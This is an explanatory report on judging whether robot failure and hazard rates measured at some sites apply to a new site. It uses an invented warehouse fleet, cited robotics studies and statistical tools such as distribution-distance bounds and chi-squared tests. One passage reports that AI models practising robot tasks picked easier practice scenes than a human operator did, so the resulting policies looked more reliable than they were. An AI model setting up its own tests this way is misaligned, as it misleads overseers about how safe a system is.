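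Reporting can also vary between conditions at the same site. In the invented fleet, the hazard rate was about 14 times as high with people nearby as without them. Part of that difference could be because nobody was there to see robots hit racks. If staff had missed half the events when no people were nearby, the true ratio would be about seven. Stoner and colleagues warn that their model cannot automatically determine whether a variable affects the true count or the reporting. An audit therefore needs to cover hours with and without people nearby.

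### Records that omit the type of failure

A complete count can still leave out important information. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor in a self-driving car that can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. They use conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) to examine what happens if the log records the number of failures but not their types. CBI gives the worst conclusion allowed by any prior belief that satisfies a few stated constraints.

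In the example, the assessor starts out 90 percent confident that the monitor makes fewer than about one error in nine billion decisions, and needs 95 percent confidence that it meets a somewhat looser limit. As long as the monitor has no failures, the missing labels make no difference. But if it fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions, an analysis that uses the type of failure requires about ten trillion more correct decisions to restore the assessor's confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as an analysis that ignores the type. Under weaker assumptions about the two error rates, no number of correct decisions is enough.

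This happens because a good monitor might almost never make one of the two errors. Seeing that error is then strong evidence that a monitor isn't good, but an entry that just reads "one failure" doesn't show which error occurred. An analysis without the error types is therefore too optimistic, even though its method is designed to be cautious. When the types are unknown, the researchers recommend calculating the result for every possible combination of types and using the worst.

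The study's reliability targets are illustrative, and it covers missing labels, not incorrect ones or uncertain counts, so it doesn't show how much under-reporting would undermine a safety claim. But it does give the invented fleet's managers a good reason to record whether a robot failed to see a person or saw the person and moved too fast.

### What each record should contain

An incident log provides only the numerator of a hazard rate, so a site also needs to record the same fields for hours without incidents.

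| Field | What to record | Use at another site |
|---|---|---|
| Policy version | Exact model and settings | An update may make older evidence less relevant |
| Robot unit | Serial number, gripper, maintenance history | Separates a faulty robot from a faulty policy |
| Site | Building and work area | Allows estimates of variation between sites |
| Task and instruction | Task type and exact wording of the command | Shows which commands the evidence covers |
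| ODD attributes | Measured values, such as lux or aisle width | Allows reweighting to a new mix of conditions |
| Exposure | Start and end times, pauses, attempts, encounters | Allows a change of denominator |
| Event | Type, force, duration, how the site found it | Allows a change of threshold and an audit |
| Intervention | Who stepped in, why, and the likely outcome otherwise | Separates the robot's record from its attendants' |

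Software can provide much of this. *Inspect Robots* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source framework for testing robots, including those controlled by general-purpose AI models. Each task specifies a scene, an instruction, a time limit, the number of trials and one or more scoring rubrics. The framework creates a record of each trial with the experimental configuration, every observation the policy received, every sequence of actions it produced, and the reason the trial ended. Reviewers can use "record editors" to add judgements, such as whether the robot behaved safely. The tools that calculate results can only read the records, so they can't change the data by accident.

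Because the records keep the observations, analysts can apply a new event definition to old trials, but only if it uses information the policy received. If the policy never received force readings, for example, the site has to store them separately. Leet and colleagues also let testers add "guards", which can modify an action or abort the trial before the robot moves. A site that uses guards should log what they change, because its hazard rate describes the policy and the guards together.

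A warehouse would also need to add the site, robot unit and ODD attributes to each record. It would need to log the time between trials too, because a robot waiting in an aisle for its next task can still be in someone's way.

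## Finding which conditions change the failure rate

Site F's managers have ten attributes on their list but can estimate a joint profile for only a few, so they need to know which ones change the hazard rate most. They can run experiments that change one condition and keep the rest fixed, or compare sites that already differ. Experiments are better at showing causes, but real sites contain conditions that nobody thought to test.

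### Varying three factors on one robot arm

In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) varied three factors on a real robot arm: the object's starting position (up to 121 grid points), the table height (three levels) and the main camera's viewpoint (three positions). They tested every combination the arm could reach, which took 2,331 trials of about a minute each. The arm ran π0, a VLA model they had further trained on three tasks: picking up a blue block, setting a cup upright, and taking the lid off a pot to put a green block inside. An operator scored each trial by how far the robot got. In the pot task, for example, 0 meant complete failure and 6 meant the block was in the pot.

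Scores fell most when the object started in parts of the table that the training demonstrations had not covered, slightly less when the camera was in a new place, and least when the table was at a new height. The researchers point out that this order depends on how far they moved things. They moved the object about 15 centimetres from the familiar areas and the camera about 75, but changed the table's height by only 2.5. The new height also lay between two heights used in training, which is an easier test than a height above both. In a warehouse whose shelves differ by half a metre, height could easily matter most. To be useful for site F, an experiment should vary each attribute by as much as site F differs from the old sites.

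The 2,331 trials took about 39 hours, which is a long time to repeat for every new policy, so the researchers used their complete data to simulate shorter tests. Each simulated test began with 30 random trials. A statistical model then predicted the score for every combination not yet tried, and a selection rule picked the next trial that would be most informative, until the test reached 100 trials in total.

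One of the models was a Gaussian process, which predicts the score in one set of conditions from the scores in similar ones. It measures the similarity of conditions $x$ and $x'$ as

$$k(x,x') = \sigma^2 \exp\left(-\sum_i \frac{(x_i-x_i')^2}{\ell_i^2}\right),$$

where $x_i$ is the value of factor $i$ and $\sigma^2$ sets how widely scores vary. The program fits a length scale $\ell_i$ for each factor. A short one means that scores change quickly as that factor changes, so the fitted length scales are a rough guide to which factors matter. After $t$ trials with scores $y_t$, the predicted score and its variance are

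$$\mu_t(x) = k_t(x)^\top (K_t+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} y_t,$$

$$\sigma_t^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_t(x)^\top (K_t+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} k_t(x).$$

Here $k_t(x)$ lists the similarity between $x$ and each past trial, $K_t$ holds the similarities among the past trials, and $\sigma_n^2$ allows for noise in the scores. The variance is small near conditions the robot has already tried and large far from them. The simplest selection rule is to run the next trial where the variance is largest.

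Choosing trials in this way typically matched the best accuracy of random testing with 20 to 40 fewer trials out of 100. A group of four neural networks did better overall than the Gaussian process, using a rule that favoured trials on which the individual networks were confident but disagreed.

The selection rule in such a test picks unusual conditions, so the plain average of the chosen trials isn't the failure rate at any site. To estimate a site's rate, a safety engineer has to weight the model's predictions by the site's operational profile. The Gaussian process also assumes that similar conditions give similar scores. If low sun through one window dazzles a robot for ten minutes a day, the model may miss the problem unless a trial happens to include it.

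### When effects do not add up

Liao and colleagues found that the effects of their factors were roughly additive. Changing the camera and the table height together lowered the score by about the sum of the drops from changing each alone. If the same were true of the invented fleet, its failure rates could be estimated from 21 numbers, one for a baseline and two for each of the ten attributes, instead of a separate rate for each of the 59,049 combinations of those attributes at three levels.

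Even in this study, additivity does not always hold. The table below gives average scores in the pot task for objects on the left half of the tabletop. All four combinations use heights and camera positions from the training data.

| | Camera at the back | Camera at the right |
|---|---:|---:|
| Table at 3 inches | 4.06 | 3.83 |
| Table at 1 inch | 3.43 | 1.00 |

Moving the camera lowered the score by 0.23 points when the table was high and by 2.43 points when it was low. An additive model fitted to the other three combinations would predict a score of 3.20 for the low table with the moved camera, more than three times the actual score. Effects can look additive on average even when one combination is far worse than the individual effects would predict.

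Conditions are even less likely to have additive effects on rare hazards, because an injury often requires two things to go wrong together. Suppose the robots in the invented fleet detect people with a camera and a laser scanner. Glare blinds the camera and dust blinds the scanner, so a robot can't detect anyone when both are present. Either condition alone leaves one sensor working and adds nothing to the hazard rate, so an experiment that varied one condition at a time would wrongly suggest that both are harmless.

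Conditions may also multiply the rate instead of adding to it. Suppose dim light doubles the invented fleet's hazard rate when nobody is nearby, from 0.10 to 0.20 events per 1,000 hours. If dim light adds the same amount when people are nearby, the rate there rises from 1.43 to 1.53. If it doubles that rate too, the rate rises to 2.86. The fleet would need about 7,500 hours in dim light with people nearby to have an 80 percent chance of telling these two cases apart with a standard statistical test, but it has only 8,400 hours with people nearby in any light. Engineers therefore have to work out from the robot's design which conditions could defeat the same safeguard, and test those conditions together.

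### Different policies have different weaknesses

Object position also mattered a lot in simulation. LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated household tasks whose test scenes are almost the same as its training scenes. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) changed the objects' appearance, their starting positions, the instructions, the tasks and the surroundings. It tested three VLA models, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, with 50 attempts at each task. The models succeed more than 90 percent of the time on the original scenes, but they nearly always failed when the positions or tasks changed. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero once an object moved by more than 0.2 of the simulator's distance units, while π0.5 still sometimes succeeded up to about 0.4.

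The models seem to have memorised movements. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the simulated arm still reached for where the bottle usually stood and closed its gripper. A warehouse robot that did the same might reach for a tote's usual place when a worker's hand is there instead.

Some changes barely affected success, but Zhou and colleagues argue that much of this apparent robustness comes from memorisation too. A policy that doesn't use information about which object it is grasping will do equally well when the object changes. Similarly, a robot that moves the same way in a safety test with and without a person in view may be good at working around people, or it may not have detected the person.

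*SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of policy, in which AI models write ordinary computer programs that find objects with image-analysis tools and then move a simulated arm. Programs by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded 94.4 percent of the time on LIBERO tasks they had practised, with new starting positions. Their success rate dropped to 66.0 percent when the simulator added hidden hardware faults, such as a moved camera, a badly calibrated arm or worn gripper pads, and to 47.7 percent under the scene changes from LIBERO-PRO.

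The 66.0 percent figure combines two very different results. The programs succeeded 90 percent of the time under faults that left the main camera in place, because they located the object again before each movement. When the camera moved, they succeeded only 9 percent of the time, because they calculated every position from where the camera used to be. A VLA model that the AI had trained on the same tasks still succeeded 69 percent of the time when the camera moved. In another set of simulated tasks, the target's distance, its rotation and the clutter around it hardly predicted whether the policies succeeded, although position was the most important factor for Liao and colleagues' arm.

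A ranking of conditions therefore applies only to the policy it was measured on. An operator that replaces one kind of policy with another needs to measure the ranking again, and further training of the same policy can also change it. When Liao and colleagues added demonstrations in conditions where their robot had failed, average scores rose, but scores in a few other conditions fell.

### Mirrors and other unlisted conditions

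The invented fleet's ODD excludes foil packaging and limits how glossy the floor can be, but it doesn't mention mirrors, which many warehouses have at blind corners. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five policies on eight simulated tasks, with one upright mirror beside the robot's work area, two upright mirrors, or a mirrored table surface. Without mirrors, the policies succeeded 60.8 to 72.5 percent of the time. Averaged over the three mirror arrangements, success fell by 10.8 to 56.7 percentage points, depending on the policy. The worst single result was a drop from 66.7 to 4.2 percent on the mirrored table.

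An upright mirror is an obstacle as well as a source of reflections, so the researchers repeated the upright-mirror tests for two policies with dull panels of the same shape. In the two-mirror tests, one policy failed with the mirrors but succeeded with the panels in 25 cases, and did the opposite in 2. For the other policy, the counts were 42 and 3. The reflections therefore caused failures that an obstacle of the same shape did not. Some robots appeared to reach for the reflected object, and others misjudged where the real one was.

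The effect also appeared on a real arm. π0.5 succeeded in 77.5 percent of 40 trials without a mirror, 52.5 percent with an upright mirror and 27.5 percent on a mirrored table. In block stacking, its successes fell from eight in ten trials to none.

For safety, the most useful result is how often the robot touched a mirror. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled the simulated robot, adding one mirror lowered the success rate only from 65.0 to 62.5 percent, but the robot touched the mirror in 55 percent of attempts. A manager who ranked conditions by task success would leave out the mirror, even though it would rank near the top by number of contacts. Liu and colleagues didn't run the dull-panel comparison for Astra, so the robot might have touched anything in that place, which in a warehouse could be a person.

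### Comparing places that already differ

An experiment on lighting and floor gloss would not have found the mirror problem. Comparing real sites can reveal that some unlisted condition matters, but it is a poor way to identify which one. The invented fleet has five sites and ten attributes, so many combinations of effects would fit the five failure rates equally well. For example, if site C has both the narrowest aisles and the most people, its high rate could be due to either.

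Comparisons within a site help because the building, robots and managers stay the same. The fleet's operator could compare failure rates in wide and narrow aisles at site C during hours with the same number of people nearby. The narrow aisles might still hold heavier stock, so it may take an experiment to find out whether aisle width changes the failure rate.

In *DexWild*, Tao, Srirama and colleagues (2025) measured how much success can change between places. They trained a robot hand on tasks such as spraying a cloth and clearing away toys. One version learned only from demonstrations with the robot, while another also learned from people who did the tasks with their own hands while wearing a sensor glove and small cameras. Across all tasks, they collected 1,395 demonstrations with the robot and 9,290 from people in 93 places. The table gives success rates.

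| Test location | Robot data only | Robot and human data |
|---|---:|---:|
| In the robot data, but with new objects | 64.7% | 79.8% |
| In the human data only | 28.5% | 75.1% |
| In neither | 22.0% | 62.7% |

The human data narrowed the gap between familiar and new places from 42.7 percentage points to 17.1. But the middle row overstates how well the second version handles new places, because it had already seen those places in the human data. The improvement also looks smaller in failure rates than in success rates. In places that were new to both versions, the first failed 2.2 times as often as in familiar ones, and the second still failed 1.8 times as often. An operator who applied the second version's failure rate from familiar places to a new building would underestimate the rate there by a factor of nearly two.

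The kind of failure can also change. In two-handed tasks in new places, Tao and colleagues observed that the version with human data made sensible attempts even when it failed, while the robot-only version often moved erratically. Erratic movement is probably more dangerous than a missed grasp, so the hazard rate could rise faster than the task failure rate.

Training in many buildings seems to reduce the differences between sites. π0.5's developers trained versions of it with data from 3 to 104 locations and tested them in mock homes that none of the versions had seen. Performance generally improved with the number of locations, and the 104-location version did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes themselves. The developers then tested π0.5 in three real homes that were also new to it, where it put dishes in sinks, items in drawers and clothes in laundry baskets. It consistently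 succeeded at these tasks, and its scores resembled those from the mock homes. But each result averages only ten trials, and the scores measure the share of steps completed, so a robot could get full marks even if it knocked over furniture along the way.

### Tests by several organisations

A developer's own test sites may be unusually tidy, so it helps when other people repeat the tests. Cui, Rayyan and colleagues (2026), in *Contact-Anchored Policies*, trained a policy to pick up objects at a point that a person or an AI model selects in the camera image. They ran the same policy on four types of robot. It succeeded 83 percent of the time on both Hello Robot's Stretch and an xArm, 79 percent on a Franka arm and 70 percent on a UR3e, whose short reach probably explains its lower score. The margins of error reach 18 points, so most of these differences could be due to chance. They also tested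 the Stretch in five scenes but each of the other robots in only one, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the robot from the effect of the place.

The researchers then sent the policy and instructions to Hello Robot, UCLA and the research institute Ai2, whose results broadly agreed with theirs. This is encouraging evidence that the policy works elsewhere, although the paper's co-authors include people from all three organisations.

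*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) spread testing across seven institutions, where testers compared seven policies on the same type of robot. For each comparison, the testers chose a scene and task, ran two policies without knowing which was which, and recorded which one did better. They then ran the other five policies on the same task, for a total of 4,284 attempts. The paired comparisons produced rankings closer to the ranking from all the attempts than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks did.

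A ranking can stay the same while every failure rate doubles, so a good ranking doesn't establish the failure rate at a new site. Atreya and colleagues also acknowledge that their design makes it hard to change one condition at a time. The testers chose tasks they found interesting, and the mix may not match the work in any warehouse or home. Before a policy joined the pool, a trained tester tried it and stood ready to intervene. This precaution is sensible, but the most dangerous policies might never appear in the results because of it.

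Whoever chooses the test conditions can also make a policy look better than it is. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on a real robot, AI models practised each task and reset the scene themselves. Practice on most tasks ended after ten successes in a row. Six practice runs reached that target, but only one of the resulting policies then succeeded in all ten scenes set up by a human operator, and two succeeded in only four each. In a task that involved pushing a T-shaped block into place, only 10 of Claude Opus 5's 64 practice starts required turning the block by more than 90 degrees, compared with 6 of the operator's 10 scenes. Similarly, a warehouse might record a misleadingly low failure rate if its staff tidy the racks before every shift.

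### Differences between robots of the same model

Two robots of the same model can differ in calibration, wear and the exact position of their cameras. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a fleet of up to 96 two-armed AgiBot G2 robots that contributed data to improve a shared policy. The researchers tested each version of the policy on two robots that had contributed no data, running 60 trials per robot for each task.

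On a phone-charging task, one version of the policy succeeded in 43 of 60 trials on the first robot and 28 of 60 on the second. This gap is the largest among more than 50 such comparisons, so part of it may be luck. With a policy trained by another method, the second robot did better, with 54 successes to the first's 45, so there is no sign that one robot was simply worse at the task. With the final version, trained on data from 16 robots, the first robot succeeded 58 times and the second 59.

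There is stronger evidence that training on too few robots can make a policy fail more often. Before the fleet training, a basic version of the phone-charging policy succeeded in 19 of 120 trials. After further training with human corrections on a single robot, it succeeded in one trial. The researchers suggest that the policy may have fitted too closely to that robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. The same training with four robots raised success to 71 of 120.

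The serial numbers in the invented fleet's records would show whether all of site C's events came from two of its robots. If they did, the managers of site F would want to know about those robots' maintenance before blaming the crowd. However, two test robots can't show how much a whole fleet varies, and the robots in this study all did fixed jobs at tables.

### From task failures to hazardous events

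Nearly all these studies measure whether a robot finished its task, usually with tens of trials per condition. Eight successes in ten trials are consistent with a true success rate from 44 to 97 percent. So few trials can reveal a condition that ruins a policy, such as a mirrored table, but not one that doubles a small failure rate.

Hazardous events are much rarer still. If a robot repeated all 2,331 of Liao and colleagues' trials and had hazardous events at the invented fleet's rate with people nearby, 1.43 per 1,000 hours, the chance of at least one occurring would be about 5 percent. Their scoring scale also would not distinguish such an event from a harmless failure, because an arm that hits something and stops gets the same score as one that stops harmlessly at the same stage.

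Task failures can still be useful warnings if engineers know how they lead to harm. Cui and colleagues asked a robot to fetch a bag of coffee beans from a cupboard, and it succeeded in six of ten attempts. In most of the failures, the robot opened the door only partway, an AI model wrongly judged that the door was open, and the robot then hit the door while reaching for the bag. Counting half-open doors would have given an early estimate of how often such collisions might happen.

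Most trials will probably produce no injuries, so experiments can instead record measurements that every trial provides, such as contact force, the closest distance to a padded dummy, and how late the robot begins to brake. Researchers still need to check how these measurements relate to the hazard rate using the fleet's real events, because a condition that makes a robot brake late may matter little if people rarely step in front of the robot.

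A condition also matters to site F only if it is more or less common there than at the old sites, because the overall rate is a weighted average. Night work could triple the hazard rate without changing the estimate if site F works the same share of nights as the others. If only site F has a mirrored wall, the managers know what share of the hours the robot spends near it but have no measured hazard rate for it, so they would have to cover the wall or test the robot in front of it.

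## Judging whether two sites are similar enough to share evidence

Site F's managers will always find differences between their building and the five in the invented fleet, which might include a mirrored wall or a different roof colour. They have to decide which differences are a reason to distrust the fleet's failure rates and which they can ignore.

### Exchangeable sites

Statisticians call a group of unknown quantities exchangeable if swapping their labels would not change anyone's beliefs about them. For the hazard rates $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_k$ of $k$ sites, this means that

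$$p(\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_k) = p(\lambda_{\pi(1)}, \dots, \lambda_{\pi(k)})$$

for every reordering $\pi$. In practice, sites are exchangeable if the managers have no reason, before seeing the event counts, to expect a higher rate at one than at another.

Exchangeable rates needn't be equal. The managers may be sure that the rates differ but not know which is highest. *The dark side of the force* describes a programme for premature babies that ran at eight sites. Analysts could assume that the programme worked equally well everywhere, or estimate each site's effect using only that site's data. Treating the eight effects as exchangeable is a compromise between these, in which each site's estimate also uses data from the other sites.

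Whether sites are exchangeable depends on what the managers know. People are nearby for 80 percent of the hours at site C but only 10 percent at B and D. Managers who know this will expect a higher overall rate at C, so the five overall rates are not exchangeable. But the rates within each condition might be, because nothing in the records suggests that an hour with people nearby is more dangerous at C than at B.

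The managers have to believe that site F's failure rates could plausibly have come from the same population as those of the other five warehouses. That would be hard to believe if the company had put its first robots in its five best-run buildings. The company doesn't have to have picked the five at random, however. *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* explains that the random-effects assumption is about an imaginary population of similar effects, and that people often misread it as a claim that somebody sampled the studies themselves.

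A comparison between two conditions sometimes transfers better than the rate under either one. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* gives the example of trials that compare two gum treatments. Some trials have patients with deeper defects or more skilled dentists, so the average improvement under either treatment isn't comparable between trials. The difference between the treatments usually is, because random assignment balances those factors within each trial. Similarly, site F could measure its own hazard rate with nobody nearby and multiply it by 14, the ratio between the two rates in the invented fleet, to estimate its rate with people nearby. However, nobody assigns people to warehouse hours at random, so the ratio may partly reflect other differences. The first event at site F with nobody nearby would also take nearly 10,000 hours, on average, to occur.

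### Similar looks and similar hazards

An obvious visual difference between sites may hardly affect a robot. *MolmoSpaces* (2026), a large collection of simulated environments, includes tests of how well the VLA models π0 and π0.5 pick up objects. Changing the brightness of the lights, which alters almost every pixel, had little effect. Covering the camera on the robot's wrist cut π0.5's success rate to 2 percent, and covering the external camera cut it to 20 percent. The wording of the instructions also mattered. π0 nearly matched π0.5 when the instructions used verbs common in a dataset that both had trained on, but with other verbs the gap was 14 percent. Two warehouses that look identical could therefore have different failure rates if their supervisors phrase commands differently.

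An average can also hide differences between tasks. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) tested a policy on long household tasks. Blurring the images lowered the success rate from 73.8 percent to 55, 22.5 and 0 percent as the blur increased. Changing the lighting barely affected the average, but only because some tasks went better and others worse. If site F had different lighting and a different mix of tasks, an unchanged average at the old sites would be weak evidence that the policy would perform as well at site F.

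The managers should therefore use experiments and the robot's design to identify the attributes that could plausibly change how often a robot hurts someone, and compare the two sites on those. A learned policy acts on images, so the colour of the racks could matter, but the managers can ignore the colour of a roof that the robots never see.

### Comparing site F with the old sites

For each attribute in the operational design domain (ODD), the managers first check whether site F falls within the range recorded at sites A to E. They then compare the operational profiles. Next, they look for conditions that occur only at site F, because a condition present 1 percent of the time hardly changes a profile, even though the old data contain no information about it. Finally, they decide whether to share the old evidence fully, after adjustment, with reduced weight, or not at all.

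Analysts should judge the sites' similarity as far as possible before looking at the event counts. Otherwise, somebody may propose dropping site C as an outlier, even though it is probably the best guide to site F because it has the most foot traffic. Dropping it would lower the pooled rate from 0.41 to 0.28 events per 1,000 hours.

### Measuring the distance between profiles

A common way to compare two profiles is the total variation distance. If condition $i$ takes up a share $P_i$ of the old site's operation and $Q_i$ of the new site's, the distance is

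$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |P_i - Q_i| .$$

The distance between two sites' condition profiles is the largest difference between the sites in the share of hours spent under any set of conditions. It is 0 if the profiles are identical and 1 if they have no condition in common. People are nearby for 23 percent of the invented fleet's hours and are expected to be nearby for 60 percent of site F's, so the distance between the fleet and site F is 0.37. The distance between sites C and F is 0.20.

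In *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025) use this distance to measure how well a set of test scenarios represents the place where a self-driving car will operate. They divide driving into 32 categories, one for each combination of two kinds each of weather, road, time of day, traffic and speed. The true profile is unknown, so they estimate it by combining observed counts with a prior guess. They vary the weight of that guess from 5 to 20 imaginary observations and report the resulting range of distances.

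In their worked example, a set of 1,600 scenarios deliberately includes extra bad weather, night driving and other difficult conditions, yet the distance is only 0.001 to 0.005. It grows almost in proportion to the weight on the prior guess, as one would expect if the scenarios' own counts had also been used as the observations of real driving. The example therefore illustrates the calculation but is poor evidence that the scenarios are representative. The researchers acknowledge that the two sets of data often come from the same source in practice, which can hide shared biases.

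They also compare only conditions inside the ODD. For site F, this would leave out the visiting lorry drivers.

The distance also depends heavily on which attributes the managers include. If site F had a blue roof and the other five had grey ones, adding roof colour to the list would raise the distance to 1, the maximum, without changing the hazard.

### From distance to failure probability

Total variation distance does put a limit on how much the failure probability can change. Let $f_i$ be the probability that an attempt fails in condition $i$, and suppose it is the same at both sites. The overall failure probabilities are $p = \sum_i P_i f_i$ at the old site and $q = \sum_i Q_i f_i$ at the new one, so

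$$q - p = \sum_i (Q_i - P_i) f_i .$$

Each set of shares adds up to 1, so the increases in some shares must equal the decreases in others, and each total is $D$. The sum is largest if the robot always fails in the conditions that became more common and never fails in the rest, which gives $q - p = D$. The same argument with the sites reversed gives

$$|q - p| \le D .$$

*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) gives a version for classifiers that uses twice this distance and adds a term for cases where the same input has different correct labels in the two places. Estimates for a robot fleet need a similar term wherever $f_i$ differs between sites, as it may when people at one site are trained staff and those at the other are lorry drivers.

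The bound is useless for rare events. If the old failure probability is 1 in 10,000 and the distance is 0.05, the new probability could be as high as 0.0501, or about 500 times the old rate. This worst case could plausibly happen if the old site had no mirrors, 5 percent of attempts at the new site were in front of a mirrored wall, and the robot failed every time it faced the mirror.

To do better, the managers need assumptions about the failures or about how the profiles differ. Suppose an old site has bright light for 50 percent of its attempts and dim light for the other 50 percent, while a new site has bright light for 55 percent and dim light for 45 percent. The distance is again 0.05. The table assumes a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 at the old site.

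| What the managers assume, besides equal $f_i$ at both sites | Highest failure probability at the new site, per 10,000 attempts |
|---|---:|
| Only that the distance is 0.05 | 501 |
| No condition has a failure probability above 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 |
| No condition is more than 1.1 times as common as before | 1.1 |
| Rényi bound, $\alpha = 2$ | 100 |
| Rényi bound, $\alpha = 10$ | 2.6 |

The second row multiplies the distance by the highest failure probability in any condition. The third row relies on the fact that if no condition's share grows by more than a factor $r$, the failure probability can't grow by more than $r$ either. This also works for rates per hour. People are nearby 2.6 times as often at site F as in the invented fleet, so site F's failure rate should be at most 2.6 times the pooled rate, or 1.07 per 1,000 hours. This bound doesn't require separate measurements of the two condition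 rates. With those rates, the estimate is 0.90 per 1,000 hours.

The last two rows use a quantity related to the Rényi divergence, which gives extra weight to conditions that have become much more common. *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation* (2018) derives a general form of the bound. For failure probabilities, it becomes

$$q \le \left(\sum_i \frac{Q_i^{\alpha}}{P_i^{\alpha-1}}\right)^{1/\alpha} p^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}, \qquad \alpha > 1.$$

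A larger $\alpha$ gives a tighter bound here but makes the result more sensitive to conditions that were rare at the old site.

Those conditions have the least data. *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with 124 lithium-ion battery failure times, very few of which were unusually early or late. It argues that a fixed limit on the ratio between two distributions is too strict in many cases. If a warehouse condition lasts ten minutes a year at the old sites and an hour a day at site F, the ratio is over 2,000. If it never occurred at the old sites, the ratio is infinite and neither kind of bound applies.

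### Comparing images from two sites

Engineers may want to compare the robots' camera images directly instead of using the list of attributes. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes one way to do this. Engineers label each image with its site, shuffle the images, train a classifier on some of them to predict the site, and test it on the rest. If the sites' images come from the same distribution, the classifier's accuracy should be about 50 percent, with a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$ for $n$ test images. With 400 test images, an accuracy above 54 percent would be evidence of a difference.

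Engineers can also use the classifier to see how the sites differ, by looking at the images it was most sure about or the features it relied on most. This could uncover an attribute that nobody had listed. However, a classifier could reach 100 percent accuracy by using a company logo on the wall, which doesn't affect safety. Training it on measurements such as aisle width and floor gloss would avoid that problem, but it would then miss unlisted attributes.

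If a classifier can't tell two sites' data apart, that is only weak evidence that the sites are similar. The survey on domain adaptation gives an example in which a simple classifier can't separate two sets of data but a more flexible one can. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) adds that classifier tests work poorly on small datasets because they can't use all the data for the final comparison. Warehouse video should be split into training and test sets by whole days, because neighbouring frames look almost the same and the classifier may otherwise recognise a particular afternoon instead of the site.

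Even a perfect classifier couldn't establish that two sites are similar enough to share evidence about rare failures. To guarantee that a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 at most doubles under the total variation bound, the distance $D$ must be at most 0.0001. At that distance, the best possible classifier is right with probability $(1+D)/2$, or 50.005 percent. Detecting such a small advantage over chance with 80 percent probability would take about 620 million independent test images.

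Another option is to measure the distance between image embeddings, the lists of numbers that a neural network uses to summarise images. *VANE* (2026) uses this to compare images from two sets of robot tests with the training data. The distance was 0.33 to 0.35 for a WidowX arm and 0.26 for a Google robot. According to the paper, this distance does not measure the physics of the robot or the difficulty of the task once the robot starts to move.

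Embedding distances can still be informative. *Beyond End-Task Success* (2026) studied robots that reuse recorded experience in new scenes. When only the scenes' appearance changed, a randomly chosen success had a smaller image distance than a randomly chosen failure 85 to 96 percent of the time. When the layout changed, this was true 70 to 91 percent of the time. But picking the best experience for a given scene by image distance worked poorly. For 50 recorded movements that the robot simply replayed, success in the original scene was uncorrelated with average success in other scenes. Site F's managers might therefore use image distance to check whether their building is very unusual, but it is a poor way to choose which of five broadly similar warehouses to learn from.

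### Testing whether the five rates are equal

Event counts provide a more direct comparison because they depend on the hazard itself. If all five sites in the invented fleet had the same rate, each would expect a number of events $e_s$ equal to its hours times the pooled rate. The chi-squared statistic measures how far the actual counts $n_s$ are from this:

$$X^2 = \sum_s \frac{(n_s - e_s)^2}{e_s} .$$

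| Site (invented) | Events | Expected with one common rate | Expected after allowing for people nearby |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 4 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| B | 2 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| C | 6 | 2.0 | 5.8 |
| D | 3 | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| E | 0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| $X^2$ | | 9.8 | 0.8 |

With one common rate, $X^2$ is 9.8, and site C contributes 7.8 of it. There are four degrees of freedom because, with the total fixed, only four of the five counts can vary freely. A value at least this large would arise by chance about 4 percent of the time. That p-value is approximate because every site has fewer than five expected events, the usual rule-of-thumb minimum.

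The last column uses separate rates for hours with and without people nearby, and $X^2$ falls to 0.8. Chance alone would produce a value at least that large more than 80% of the time (p > 0.8), so the difference in crowding is enough to explain the differences between the sites. It may not be the real explanation, because any attribute that follows the same pattern would fit about as well. The test is also somewhat circular, since the two rates come from the same 15 events.

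The test had too few events to detect even large differences reliably, so it does not show that the sites are similar once crowding is taken into account. Site E would need at least three events in its 2,000 hours to differ from the fleet at the 5 percent level. If its true rate were twice the fleet's pooled rate, the chance of that would be only 22 percent. An 80 percent chance of detecting the doubled rate would require about 22,000 hours at site E.

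A better approach is to estimate how much the rates could differ. Site E had no events in 2,000 hours, while the other four sites had 15 in 35,000. The 95 percent upper limit on the ratio of E's rate to theirs is 3.9. If the managers had decided beforehand to treat sites as similar only when they could rule out a ratio above 2, site E would not count as similar, even though its rate doesn't differ significantly from the others'.

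In their 2025 paper on scenario-based testing, Zhao and colleagues apply a similar standard to driving simulators. In their example, a car has 17 near-misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4 percent) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25 percent). An ordinary significance test would find no clear difference, but the researchers require 95 percent confidence that the two rates agree to within 2 percentage points, and the data support only 83 percent. They warn that when failures are very rare, a small sample will usually contain none, so an inaccurate simulator can seem to match reality. Similarly, two warehouses that have each run for a month without an accident could seem alike even if their failure rates differ.

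### How driverless-car developers compare places

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has to judge whether each new city is similar enough to share evidence with the cities it already serves. *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) announced driverless operation in Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando. The company compares its cars' driving in each new city with a proven baseline, looks for unusual local characteristics, and refines the software if necessary. It reports that it finds fewer of these local differences with each new city. The announcement gives no thresholds for deciding that a city is similar enough. Changing the software also complicates the comparison, because the earlier driving record comes from an older version.

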